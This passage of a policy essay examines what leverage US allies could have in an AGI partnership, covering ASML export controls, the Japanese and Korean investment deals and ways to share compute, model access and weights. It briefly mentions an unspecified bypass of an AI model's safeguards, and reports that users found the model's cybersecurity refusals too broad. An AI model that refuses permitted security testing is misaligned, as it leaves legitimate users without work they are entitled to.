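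The rules are meant to block sales, so they would not by themselves require ASML to supply an American project. Negele and colleagues warn that delaying machines for TSMC, or refusing to maintain them, would risk breaching the foreign direct product rule. Even without a breach, the United States could retaliate by cutting off ASML's supply of American parts.

### What former officials said about ASML

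The most direct evidence on Dutch leverage comes from interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in export-control negotiations between 2022 and 2024. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of a longer paper, Dylan asks whether controlling a chokepoint lets a middle power (an advanced economy other than the United States or China) change or constrain a leading power's decisions. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, chose ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that if any chokepoint gave its government leverage, this one should.

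The negotiations concerned deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are older than EUV machines but can still make fairly advanced chips. The Netherlands had been keeping EUV machines out of China since 2019.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urges allies to adopt similar controls |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
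| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's most advanced immersion machines |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States sets the de minimis share at zero for some less advanced ASML machines |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts its own controls on the less advanced machines, so the American rule no longer applies to them |
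| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

Japan was also a party to the January 2023 deal, which CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* tried to reconstruct from public evidence.

At first sight, the Dutch did quite well. The United States restricted its own companies first, and a senior American official publicly called this a "down payment". ASML then had time to sell more machines to China, whose share of its immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

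The interviews suggest instead that the United States restricted its own companies because it expected this to slow Chinese chip production, and that the Dutch acted under American pressure. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the January 2023 deal in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington noticed the surge in shipments. One former American official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

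American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some also worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. No former American official cited possible Dutch retaliation as a reason to delay the rule.

The worry about redesigned products suggests that allies could gain leverage by building substitutes for American parts, which would give Washington a reason to be careful. But that leverage would take years to develop, and ASML can't easily move its light-source business out of San Diego.

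The interviews also show how hard it is for a government to bargain with a private company's products. The scale of ASML's sales to China surprised the Dutch government. When the Americans complained, ASML's chief executive blamed the government, according to one American official.

### The conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions. It must control something that leading powers cannot easily replace. Cutting off access must harm the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation, including in areas such as finance and security, long enough to matter. The Netherlands meets the first condition, but stopping EUV deliveries would badly damage ASML, and the country relies on the United States for its defence.

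The second condition is probably too strict. A threat can work if the leading power would lose less by giving in than by refusing, even if carrying out the threat would hurt the weaker side more. The relative harm still matters, because it affects whether anyone believes the threat. But an ally that asks for guaranteed use of a finished model needs less leverage than one that asks for a veto over training.

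The study is a limited guide to an AGI partnership. It covers one case under one administration. The Dutch were defending ASML's sales to China, not withholding machines to win access to American technology. They do not seem to have made an explicit threat, so the case mainly tests whether an ally gains influence just by holding a chokepoint. Former American officials may also be reluctant to say they feared a much smaller ally.

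The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) notes that the bill also covers support for machines already in China. The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

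The Dutch foreign ministry said in November that such measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government had already sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill. There is no public sign that it has threatened to withhold machines from American customers. Concern for alliances restrained the Biden administration but may be weaker now, which would leave the Netherlands more exposed than in 2022.

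### The case for using chokepoints

Other writers see more potential in these exports. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage". Leicht argues in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* that as AI makes intelligence cheaper, the other things an economy needs become the main constraints. An AI system might design a vaccine quickly, for example, but someone still has to manufacture it. If the United States were only slightly ahead of China, it would want German and Japanese factories to help it turn better AI into economic and military strength.

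This is a good argument that allies will remain useful, but a weaker one that they will have influence. Europe and Japan were useful to the space station in 2001 and still could not stop the American cuts. Leicht advises governments to negotiate as early as they can, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialization as one of four strategies. It advises countries to invest in one or two niches, block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and offer specialized capabilities to AI developers in return for guaranteed long-term access. It cites as a warning the 2014 sale of the British company DeepMind to Google, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain. This advice could help a country meet Dylan's first condition but would do little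 to help it withstand retaliation.

China has shown that a chokepoint can work when its owner can withstand retaliation. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, according to Rhodium Group. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements, similar to the American rules, for foreign-made magnets containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. It then postponed the measure for a year under a trade truce with the United States. China's threat was more credible than a Dutch one would be because China has a huge home market and does not rely on American protection.

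Several allies acting together might come closer to meeting all three conditions. Micron would struggle to replace Korean memory if it also lost access to new ASML machines and Japanese materials. Retaliating against several allies at once would also hurt the United States more than retaliating against the Netherlands alone.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling AI chips to an allied project, the allies would restrict exports of EUV machines, raw materials and possibly memory. This would hurt Nvidia, which might then lobby Washington to allow the sales. The threat is more plausible than most because the United States would only have to keep selling chips to avoid it.

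The main difficulty is keeping the group together. EU countries control their own export licences, and Casteels points out that Washington prefers to negotiate with one capital at a time. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Without Japan and South Korea, the group would lose its memory chips and many of its chipmaking materials, and would again depend mostly on ASML.

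### A $500 billion alternative

Allies could also improve their position by having an alternative in case the United States offers poor terms. The most ambitious option is to build their own frontier AI developer, which Leicht estimates would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

More than half of the money, $275 billion to $300 billion, would pay for data centres with about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Leicht allows $80 billion for subsidies and payments to keep the support of voters and industries, $65 billion for staff, and $50 billion for buying existing companies and renting computers until the new ones are ready. The other items, including energy and access to American coding agents, total about $16 billion.

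The EU, Canada and Australia could together probably afford $125 billion a year, but would find it hard to agree on spending it. The EU's InvestAI programme has a target of €200 billion, of which only about €7 billion was new public money when Negele and colleagues wrote. In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost, which would put it near $600 billion by December 2026.

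A more serious problem is the project's need for American chips and, at first, American coding agents, since the United States could refuse to supply either. Leicht's answer, the coercion shield, would require the allies to use their chokepoints successfully just to build their alternative. If they could do that, they might be able to use the same threat to get a share in an American project instead.

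Leicht himself concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful about a joint effort, but says keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. For now, the United States has little reason to believe allies would pay for such a project, so the prospect is unlikely to win them better terms.

A smaller commitment might help more. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues that Leicht's all-or-nothing approach overlooks a less daunting first step for allies. Leicht objects that a developer a few months behind the frontier would be no substitute if the United States withheld its best models. That objection is strong if the aim is independence, but even a second-rate alternative would reduce what allies lose by rejecting a bad offer. Data centres they had already built would also be better evidence of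 their intentions than a plan.

Allies can also use near-frontier Chinese models, which Washington could not cut off because anyone can download them. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that allies should stop sending AI chips to the United States and turn to China if Washington denies them adequate access. Japan and South Korea could hardly make that threat believable while they rely on American forces for defence.

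An ally can download a Chinese model, by contrast, without changing alliances. The model would be good enough for much office work, but a poor substitute where the best model matters, such as in defending against new cyberattacks. Leicht expects followers to find it harder to keep up as American developers restrict access to their best systems. If Leicht is right, Chinese models will be less useful to allies as an alternative in a few years than they are today.

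## The 2025 trade deals: allied capital without control

In 2025 Japan and South Korea both faced American tariffs of 25%. Each got a rate of 15% by agreeing to invest in the United States, with Japan promising $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion. A government can pledge money more easily than it can pledge a private company's machines. Both deals list AI and semiconductors among the sectors eligible for investment. The deals show what terms Washington asks for when allies bring capital, although the allies were bargaining for tariff relief and not for access to AI.

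The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) divides the Korean total into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other strategic investments. Only the $200 billion works like the Japanese pledge. The shipbuilding part can include Korean companies' own investments, guarantees and ship finance, and the United States takes no share of the profits, according to Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025).

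### Who chooses and who pays

The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the governments of Japan and the United States, signed on 4 September 2025, lets the American president choose the projects. An investment committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends them. It should first consult a second committee, with members from both countries, which can give strategic and legal advice but cannot block a project. Once Japan learns of the president's choice, it has at least 45 business days to pay in dollars.

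The United States sets up and manages a separate company for each investment. Japan supplies the money but has no role in management. The two governments also agree that neither owes the other a fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty that someone managing another's money usually has to act in that person's interest.

South Korea's memorandum, signed on 14 November 2025, follows the same design but adds some protection for the investor.

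| | Japan | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money under these terms | $550 billion | $200 billion |
| Who selects projects | US president | US president, from projects the American committee considers commercially reasonable |
| Most the ally must pay in a year | No limit | $20 billion |
| Deadline of 19 January 2029 | Applies to investments | Applies to commitments; payments can come later |
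| Preference for the ally's firms | As suppliers, where feasible | As suppliers and project managers, where feasible |
| If returns are too low | No provision | Talks on a new split if Korea is unlikely to recover its money within 20 years |
| Legally binding | No | No |

Korea also wrote safeguards into its own law. A project can go ahead only if Korea's projected returns cover the principal and interest, Herald Business reported. But a parliamentary subcommittee can approve a project that fails this test if national security or supply chains require it, according to KEI's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act*.

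Either ally may refuse to fund a project after consulting the United States, but the president may then put tariffs on the ally's goods at any rate he chooses, and the ally loses part of its investment income. Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025) quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Japan's tariffs would go "back up" if it did not abide by the terms.

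### Ten billion dollars under the Japanese terms

According to Chou of the Hudson Institute, the two governments announced in July 2025 that the United States would keep 90% of the profits and Japan 10%, but did not explain how this would work. The September memorandum gives Japan better terms. The two governments split the cash from a project equally until each has received a set amount. After that, the United States gets 90% and Japan 10%.

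An appendix defines the set amount as interest on Japan's outstanding money, an instalment of principal and any arrears. The yearly instalment is at least one-twentieth of the investment. KEI's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) describes the equal split in the similar Korean deal as lasting until Korea has recovered its investment. The Japanese definition, however, reads more naturally as a quota for each period, because it carries any shortfall into the next. That would favour the United States when a project does well, because the 90–10 split would apply to any surplus from the start.

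Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a power plant that will run for at least 20 years. Assume an interest rate of 5% and the same cash flow every year. In the first year Japan's quota is $500 million of interest plus $500 million of principal, or $1 billion. In the second year it falls to $975 million, because Japan earns interest only on the principal it has not yet recovered.

If the plant produces $2 billion a year, each government gets $1 billion in the first year. In the second, each gets $975 million, then the United States takes $45 million of the remaining $50 million and Japan takes $5 million. By the twentieth year, each government's quota is down to $525 million, so Japan receives $620 million in total and the United States $1.38 billion.

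| Cash from the plant each year | Japan's total over 20 years | US total over 20 years | Still owed to Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $1.6 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $2 billion | $16.2 billion | $23.8 billion | Nothing |

These figures exclude American taxes, which would reduce Japan's share. They also simplify the memorandum's order of payments by treating arrears like the unpaid balance of a loan.

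If the plant earns $1 billion a year, a 10% return on its cost, Japan's half covers only the interest. The plant must earn about 16% of its cost each year for Japan to recover its money with interest in 20 years. The United States receives at least as much as Japan in every case without investing cash, although it intends to help with land, permits and finding customers.

Japan also gains little when a project does very well. The plant in the last row earns $8 billion more than the one above it, and $7.8 billion of that goes to the United States. A lender would accept such a limit on its profit, but it would normally collect its instalments before the owner took anything. Japan does not have that priority, so it bears much of the risk an owner would.

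The penalty for refusing a project can also be expensive. Suppose Japan owned the rights to this $2 billion a year and then declined to fund a $1 billion project. Its quota would no longer include interest, so in the first year it would get $600 million instead of $1 billion. This would continue until the United States had collected an extra $1 billion, which would take about three years. Japan would lose about as much as the project would have cost and have no share in it. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the penalty applies to projects Japan has already fully funded.

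### What the money has gone to

Korea made its first payment, $2.4 billion, on 1 October 2026. It was for Project Star, a $22.3 billion gas-fired power plant in Encinal, Texas. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects* (2026) describes the plant as "dedicated to supplying power to co-located data centers". The 6,472-megawatt plant is due to open its first stage in 2029 and reach full operation in 2032, according to the department's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Korea will pay the entire cost, while the American companies Related and NextEra will run the project.

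On 15 October the United States asked Korea for another $7.6 billion (권 2026, *정부, 대미투자 1호 사업에 76억달러 추가 송금 검토…확정시 누적 송금 규모 100억달러*). It wants the money by 22 December, and Korea's investment corporation plans to decide before then (Lee 2026, *Korea to decide by Dec. 22 on $7.6 bil. US funding request*).

Korea's first payment under the deal went entirely to electricity for AI. Korea's other projects are less certain and less closely tied to AI. *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (Lee, 2026) describes a framework for eight nuclear reactors costing up to $120 billion and a review of a gas project in Alaska. President Trump presented the reactors as already part of the package, but Korea's industry minister said final decisions would wait for sites, schedules, a commercial review and parliamentary procedures.

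Japan's projects began earlier, and most of the money in the first round, announced in February 2026, is also for AI's electricity. About $33 billion of the roughly $36 billion is for a gas-fired power plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, meant largely to supply AI data centres. The rest is for two projects that have little to do with AI: a diamond-grit factory led by Element Six, which is not a Japanese company, and an existing offshore project called GulfLink, which gets about $2 billion. A semiconductor plant followed in the third round, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026).

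The chip plant is a little surprising. Osterberg had argued in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU* that such plants fit this type of deal poorly, because chipmakers want to own and control their factories and can easily raise money elsewhere. He was writing about the Korean deal, and Japan's choice suggests that the problem can be overcome. Still, governments may have found it easier to start with power plants, because one company can own a power plant while another runs it.

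### What Korea can find out about its plant

The Korean government said that under the contract for the Texas plant, it would receive regular reports, the Americans would make efforts to disclose how they spent the money, and major changes to the project would need Korean consent. The consent clause gives Korea a real decision right, but only to protect the agreed plan, not to shape a new one.

The information rights have worked badly so far. Two months after the payment, Korea still did not know which companies had received its money, according to 채 (2026), *정부, 미국에 3조2000억원 보내고 어디에 썼는지조차 파악 못 해*, which relays a report in the newspaper Chosun Ilbo. The American companies had also declined to name the possible buyers of the electricity, calling the information commercially sensitive. The contract sets no deadline for reports, so Korea has little to enforce. There had also been no progress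 on appointing the project manager Korea recommended.

Two months is a short time in a project that will take years, and the companies do not expect to finalize contracts with power buyers until 2027. Those contracts will determine whether Korea gets its money back. Nam (2026), in *Korea's first US investment hinges on long-term power buyers*, reports a government estimate that the project could generate up to $45.4 billion over 20 years. 채 treats about the same sum as what Korea alone would recover. If the $45.4 billion is the total for both governments, Korea's half would be $22.7 billion, barely more than it is putting in and far too little to cover interest. Korea's own profitability test suggests that 채 is probably right.

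Korea has not always used the safeguards it does control. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea-US Strategic Investment Corp. grilled over risk management* that an opposition lawmaker said the investment corporation had sent the $2.4 billion before its risk committee held a legally required meeting. The corporation's president replied that it had assessed the risks with the government before deciding.

### The pledges after the Supreme Court ruling

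In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorize the president to impose the broad tariffs behind the deals. Both memoranda allow either government to withdraw at any time by written notice, so Japan and Korea could have tried to leave.

Japan and Korea kept to their deals after the ruling. Korea's parliament then passed the law that funds the country's investments, and Korea began paying in October. Japan kept announcing projects. KEI points out that the administration was already looking for other ways to impose tariffs, and that separate tariffs on important Korean exports survived the ruling. In January, before the ruling, Trump had threatened Korea with a 25% tariff for moving too slowly.

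This suggests that the allies feared any particular tariff less than the president's power to impose another. They may have had other reasons to stay, including their dependence on American military protection. Either way, the pledges were not easy to abandon, even though they had no legal force. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* notes that the American order implementing the Japanese deal gives Washington "persistent leverage", because the president can amend the order if Japan falls short.

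The allies have no comparable leverage over the United States. Washington says it does not intend to raise the agreed tariffs while they keep paying, but KEI warns that this might not stop new tariffs over other disputes, such as defence costs or digital trade. KEI is registered in the United States as an agent of a Korean public research institute, so it has some reason to stress the risks to Korea, but the text supports its reading.

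### The European total

The European Union's pledge is looser. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and that European companies were expected to invest another $600 billion in the United States by 2028. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) describes the chip purchases as a commitment, which is stronger than the statement's wording.

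European buyers would at least own the chips. The $600 billion is a forecast of what private companies will invest, and the European Commission cannot order them to invest it. The European deal has no common fund for the president to direct and no 90–10 split. The European, Japanese and Korean headline figures add up to $1.5 trillion, but that total combines government money, shipyard investments and corporate plans that might have gone ahead anyway.

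### Gulf funds as shareholders

Some Gulf investors have bought shares in American AI ventures. When OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025, it named the Abu Dhabi fund MGX as one of four initial equity funders. SoftBank was to have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, but the announcement included no comparable role for MGX.

American investment screening discourages foreign investors from asking for more. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review even a small stake in a company that works with critical technologies if the investor would get any of the following:

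- access to non-public technical information
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- a part in important decisions beyond voting its shares

The law does not forbid these rights, but an investor can often avoid a review by giving them up. Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, changed a planned share sale to the Abu Dhabi company G42 so that the shares would carry no votes, according to its 2024 listing documents. CFIUS cleared the sale in March 2025. In 2024, a unit of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX, and CNBC reported that these shares also carried no votes.

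A shareholder without a vote still has a better financial deal than Japan. If the company's value triples, the stake's value does too, and the US government does not take 90% of the surplus. The Gulf investors also chose which companies to back. But the rights that trigger a review are the ones an allied government would need to learn what an AI company was training and to influence it.

### What the allies got for their money

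The deals are easier to defend as trade policy than as investments. A tariff ten percentage points lower saves up to $10 billion a year on every $100 billion of goods, which is half of Korea's maximum annual payment. Korea may also get its money back. KEI adds that the Korean deal could lower the cost of capital for strategic projects and create business for Korean companies.

The nuclear framework is the best example. Two of the eight reactors would be of Korean design, and Korea's industry minister said the framework would amend a settlement that had kept that design out of the American market. Unlike the Texas plant, the framework would also include a stake in a company. Korean companies would buy 5% to 10% of the American reactor maker Westinghouse, on terms still to be negotiated.

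The main weakness of this defence is that the United States itself had threatened the tariffs. A lawmaker from Korea's ruling party said the investment would have been difficult to pursue without Trump's "unusual tariff policies". KEI also sees a moral hazard, because the United States chooses the projects and takes most of the surplus while Korea bears the losses. The United States could therefore prefer riskier projects than Korea would choose.

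Critics are mostly right that the allies bought no say. The allies have advisory committees, a costly right to refuse and, in Korea's case, consent over major changes to the Texas plant. Neither memorandum gives them a vote on which projects go ahead or reserves any electricity, computing time or model access for the ally that pays. Korea is paying the full cost of the Texas plant and will own none of it, whereas the United States pays about 9% of ITER's construction cost and has access to all the results.

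The deals with Japan and Korea are good evidence of what Washington asks for when it can make a strong threat and the ally has urgent trade problems. They are weaker evidence about a voluntary AGI partnership, because neither memorandum shows that the ally asked for computing capacity and was refused. Another administration might also offer better terms than the Trump administration, which negotiated both deals.

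Korea could still ask for more, because it pays for the Texas plant in instalments. After the first one, it still held almost nine-tenths of the money. If it sends the $7.6 billion, it will hold a little over half. Before then, it could make a modest request, such as a deadline for the spending reports or the names of the likely power buyers. Europe was in a similar position when it still had a module to deliver to the space station, but Korea also faces a threat of US tariffs on its cars.

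## What an allied share of an AGI project could consist of

Korea is paying for a power plant that will supply American data centres, in return for a claim on the plant's income. If Korea had wanted a share of the AI instead, it would have had to decide what to ask for. That question was fairly easy on the space station because partners could ask for racks and crew hours, which anyone can count and which the United States could not suddenly take away without disrupting its own station.

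An AGI project could share at least seven things with allies. They differ in whether one partner's share leaves less for the others, and in what remains if the partnership breaks down.

| Form of share | How to measure it | Does it leave less for others? | Can the lead state cut it off remotely? | What the partner holds after a break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for running models | Chip-hours a day, on a stated type of chip | Yes | Yes, if it controls the data centre | Work already done |
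| Access to the strongest model | Same model and limits, on the same day, as a named group of US users | Permission does not; capacity does | Yes, within hours | Answers already received |
| Copy of the weights | Which model, and how soon after training | No | No | A working model that ages |
| Revenue or equity | Percentage | Yes | No, but it can block payments | A legal claim to money |
| Licences to discoveries | Registered inventions in agreed fields | No | Not for inventions already disclosed | The licences, if irrevocable |
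| Seconded staff | Number of posts and level of access | Slightly | Yes, by closing accounts | What the staff learned |
| Data centre on allied soil | Megawatts or chips, and who owns them | Yes | The model, but not the building | Building, power supply and perhaps chips |

### One million accelerator-hours a day

Compute is the closest equivalent to crew time. Suppose a project had one million accelerator-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) to share each day, the output of about 41,700 chips running around the clock. The table applies the percentages that the station's partners negotiated for power and crew time, first to the whole pool and then to what remains after the project takes out the compute it needs to train its next model.

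| Partner | Share | Hours a day, no training | Hours a day, 60% used for training | Hours a day, 90% used for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 76.6% | 766,000 | 306,400 | 76,600 |
| Japan | 12.8% | 128,000 | 51,200 | 12,800 |
| Europe | 8.3% | 83,000 | 33,200 | 8,300 |
| Canada | 2.3% | 23,000 | 9,200 | 2,300 |

Japan's 128,000 hours are only about a fifth of the 660,000 hours a day that the 27,500 chips planned for its Noetra project could supply. A real AGI project would probably have a far larger pool. The three million chips in Leicht's budget for an allied developer would provide 72 million hours a day, and Europe's 8.3% share would be about six million.

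Japan could still want its 128,000 hours, because Noetra's chips cannot run the best American model without that model's weights. So the number of hours matters less than which model Japan can use during them. If a strong model needs a full accelerator-hour for an engineering task and a weaker one needs six minutes, Europe could get 83,000 excellent results a day or 830,000 mediocre ones. A lead state could supply only the weaker model and still deliver every hour it owed. The type of chip matters too, since a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one.

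An allied share could also include a say in the model's restrictions. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found them too broad. A European grid operator could have thousands of hours available and still have the model refuse to test the grid's software for weaknesses. On the station, Europe chooses its own experiments within the treaty's rules. An equivalent right would let a partner ask for looser restrictions for named institutions, at least where American institutions already have them.

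The training columns show a situation like the station's in 2001, when maintenance took most of a three-person crew's time and the partners' percentages applied only to the little that was left. The comparison is imperfect because training produces something valuable. Europe might gladly give up 50,000 hours a day for a few months if it had a right to use the resulting model. Without that right, it would be giving up those hours for a better model that only the Americans could be sure of using. An agreement could cap the share of compute that goes to training, or give every partner whose hours went into a model the right to use it.

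### Access to the strongest model

Under a rule like ITER's, every member could use the same model regardless of how much it had paid. Giving one more ally permission to use the model would cost almost nothing, but supplying the computing power to run it would cost money. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, calls access to a frontier model zero-sum, because each new user needs computing power that the leading developers are already short of. He thinks American firms might get to buy access first, or that access might go to whoever can pay the most. ITER's members could postpone deciding how to divide machine time because they had no working machine. In an AGI project, partners would compete for computing time from the start, and a country with equal access but no quota could not prove that it was getting too little.

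The station's rule has the opposite weakness, since it would give Canada 23,000 hours of use but let the lead state choose the model. The two rules would work better together, with ITER's rule determining which model a partner may use and the station's rule determining how much. A partner that paid 2% would then get as good a model as one that paid 13%, but for fewer hours.

"Strongest" also needs a definition. In the June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Leicht separated three versions of what he calls "access parity". An ally could ask for the models that the US commercial market gets, the restricted models that vetted companies get, or the models that the US government gets. He thinks parity with the commercial market is a reasonable request and that the other two would be harder to negotiate. None of the three clearly covers the models that developers use only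 internally, which would matter a great deal in an AGI project because developers would use them to help build the next model.

### A copy of the weights

A copy of the model's weights is the only form of access that the lead state cannot switch off. But Just Security, a journal of national security law, points out that a holder can also modify the model for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. The lead state therefore has more reason to refuse allies a copy of the weights than any other form of access.

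The copy would also soon be out of date. A government that had received the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model for cybersecurity, in June 2026 would have been a version behind by late September, because Mythos 5.1 was out by then.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which the project encrypts the weights, gives each founding member a part, and decrypts them only if two-thirds of the founders agree (six of the nine it proposes). This is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights in some form to run the model, and half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. Unless the chips themselves could keep the weights secret from whoever runs the building, the split would protect stored copies much better than working ones. Forethought makes the idea conditional on technical feasibility.

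### Money, inventions and people

Equity is easy to divide, and an ally is more likely to keep it after a dispute than to keep log-in access. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the project and the eight other founders 15% between them, which is less than 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to all countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, half split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to pay for successive training runs.

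An ally with 2% of the equity would receive $2 billion of every $100 billion the project paid out, which would be useful compensation if AI disrupted its economy. But if compute were scarce, the ally might still find nobody willing to sell it the access it needed. An ally that wants to use the model should therefore ask for hours of compute, and treat equity as insurance against losing its tax base.

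Licences to discoveries would be worth most to countries with factories. Leicht worries that a country with a few months' head start could patent what its AI finds before others do, according to Reed's edited version of the interview. A licence like the ones ITER members grant each other for fusion research would address that worry, but it would be hard to limit. ITER produces inventions in one field, and its members can usually tell which ones came from the project. A general-purpose model might contribute to almost every new drug and material in the American economy, and Washington would not agree to license them all. A workable licence would probably cover only discoveries made with the project's own compute, in fields the partners had listed. Partners would also need a register of inventions so that they knew which licences to request.

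Seconded staff would bring home knowledge that no government can revoke, much as the companies that build ITER's magnets keep what they learn. They could also warn their governments that a much larger training run had begun. But their access would not be secure. The US directive of 12 June 2026 covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A Dutch engineer on loan to an AGI project could lose access in the same way, and would be of little use to the project or to the Netherlands until it was restored.

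### Data centres on allied soil

An ally's share could include hosting a data centre, which the lead state could not remove remotely. A host such as Norway would control the land, the permits and the grid connection, and could shut the site down. If the lead state withdrew its model, the host would still have the building and possibly the chips, depending on who owned them. It could run a weaker model on any chips it kept.

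The lead state would also decide which weights could be stored at an ally's site. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule on advanced chips and the storage of advanced weights that sorted every country into one of three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. The concern behind the rule remains, and Leicht observes that many countries have not begun to think about securing data centres against theft. An ally with a poorly guarded site might be allowed to host only older models.

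Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country a kill switch for the project's data centres. This would let an ally punish an American takeover by shutting the data centres down, but it would not give the ally a right to use them. Pressing the switch would stop everyone's computing, including the ally's own, so an ally would be reluctant to press it because it had received a few thousand fewer hours of computing time than it was owed.

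Leicht's main proposal, "compute for access", is based on the physical location of data centres. *Import Imperatives* describes government-backed agreements between a country and American developers. The country helps a developer build data centres quickly, perhaps by providing cheap energy, and the developer guarantees access for the country's government and sets terms for the country's companies. Leicht suggests offering about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, built within one to two years, in return for parity with the US commercial market. Chatham House's advice on guaranteed long-term access follows similar reasoning.

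At roughly two kilowatts a chip, including cooling, a one-gigawatt data centre would run half a million chips and supply 12 million accelerator-hours a day. If the host kept 51% of them, as Europe does with its laboratory on the station, it would have about six million hours a day. Access parity alone would give the host the same chance to buy hours as American customers, but would not guarantee it any. The comparison is a little unfair to Leicht, because Europe paid for its laboratory and he expects American companies to pay for most of the data centre. Still, a host that supplies land, power and speed could reasonably ask for a reserved number of hours as well as parity.

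Leicht responds to the problem of enforcement by arguing that both sides would have something to lose. If the developer broke its promise, the host could withhold power and leave the developer with an idle data centre. If Washington ordered a restriction, the developer and its suppliers would lobby for an exemption to protect their investment. Reed objected in the interview that the companies would be powerless if the government decided to cut off access. The events of 2026 give some support to both arguments.

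### Who got access in 2025 and 2026

As far as Leicht knew, no data-centre deal had guaranteed the host country access to frontier models by June 2026. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get permission to import the chips, so it lacked the leverage to ask for more. OpenAI had partly withdrawn from its Stargate site in Norway, which became a Microsoft project. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought food standards into the talks in December 2025. OpenAI also backed away from its British data-centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

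Access to the models was narrow from the start. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, allied governments found that the privileged partners were a small selection of US corporations, according to Leicht. OpenAI also limited the release of its own cybersecurity model.

The directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic understood that the government issued it because of a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Reed cited a Wired report that the government was also reacting to Anthropic giving SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials accused of links to China, access to Mythos. If so, one allied firm's access contributed to everyone else losing theirs. The European Commission responded that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,'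 EU Commission warns*, 2026).

Leicht told Reed on 19 June that the episode was a red herring, because no market had Fable and Britain was therefore no worse off than the United States. That was correct for Fable, which returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but less true of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early American testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept a preview version while the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In late June the US government let certain US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before the general restrictions ended (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026).

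ENISA, which defends European networks, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The EU had to negotiate for access (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). While ENISA waited, others already had a tool for finding weaknesses in those networks.

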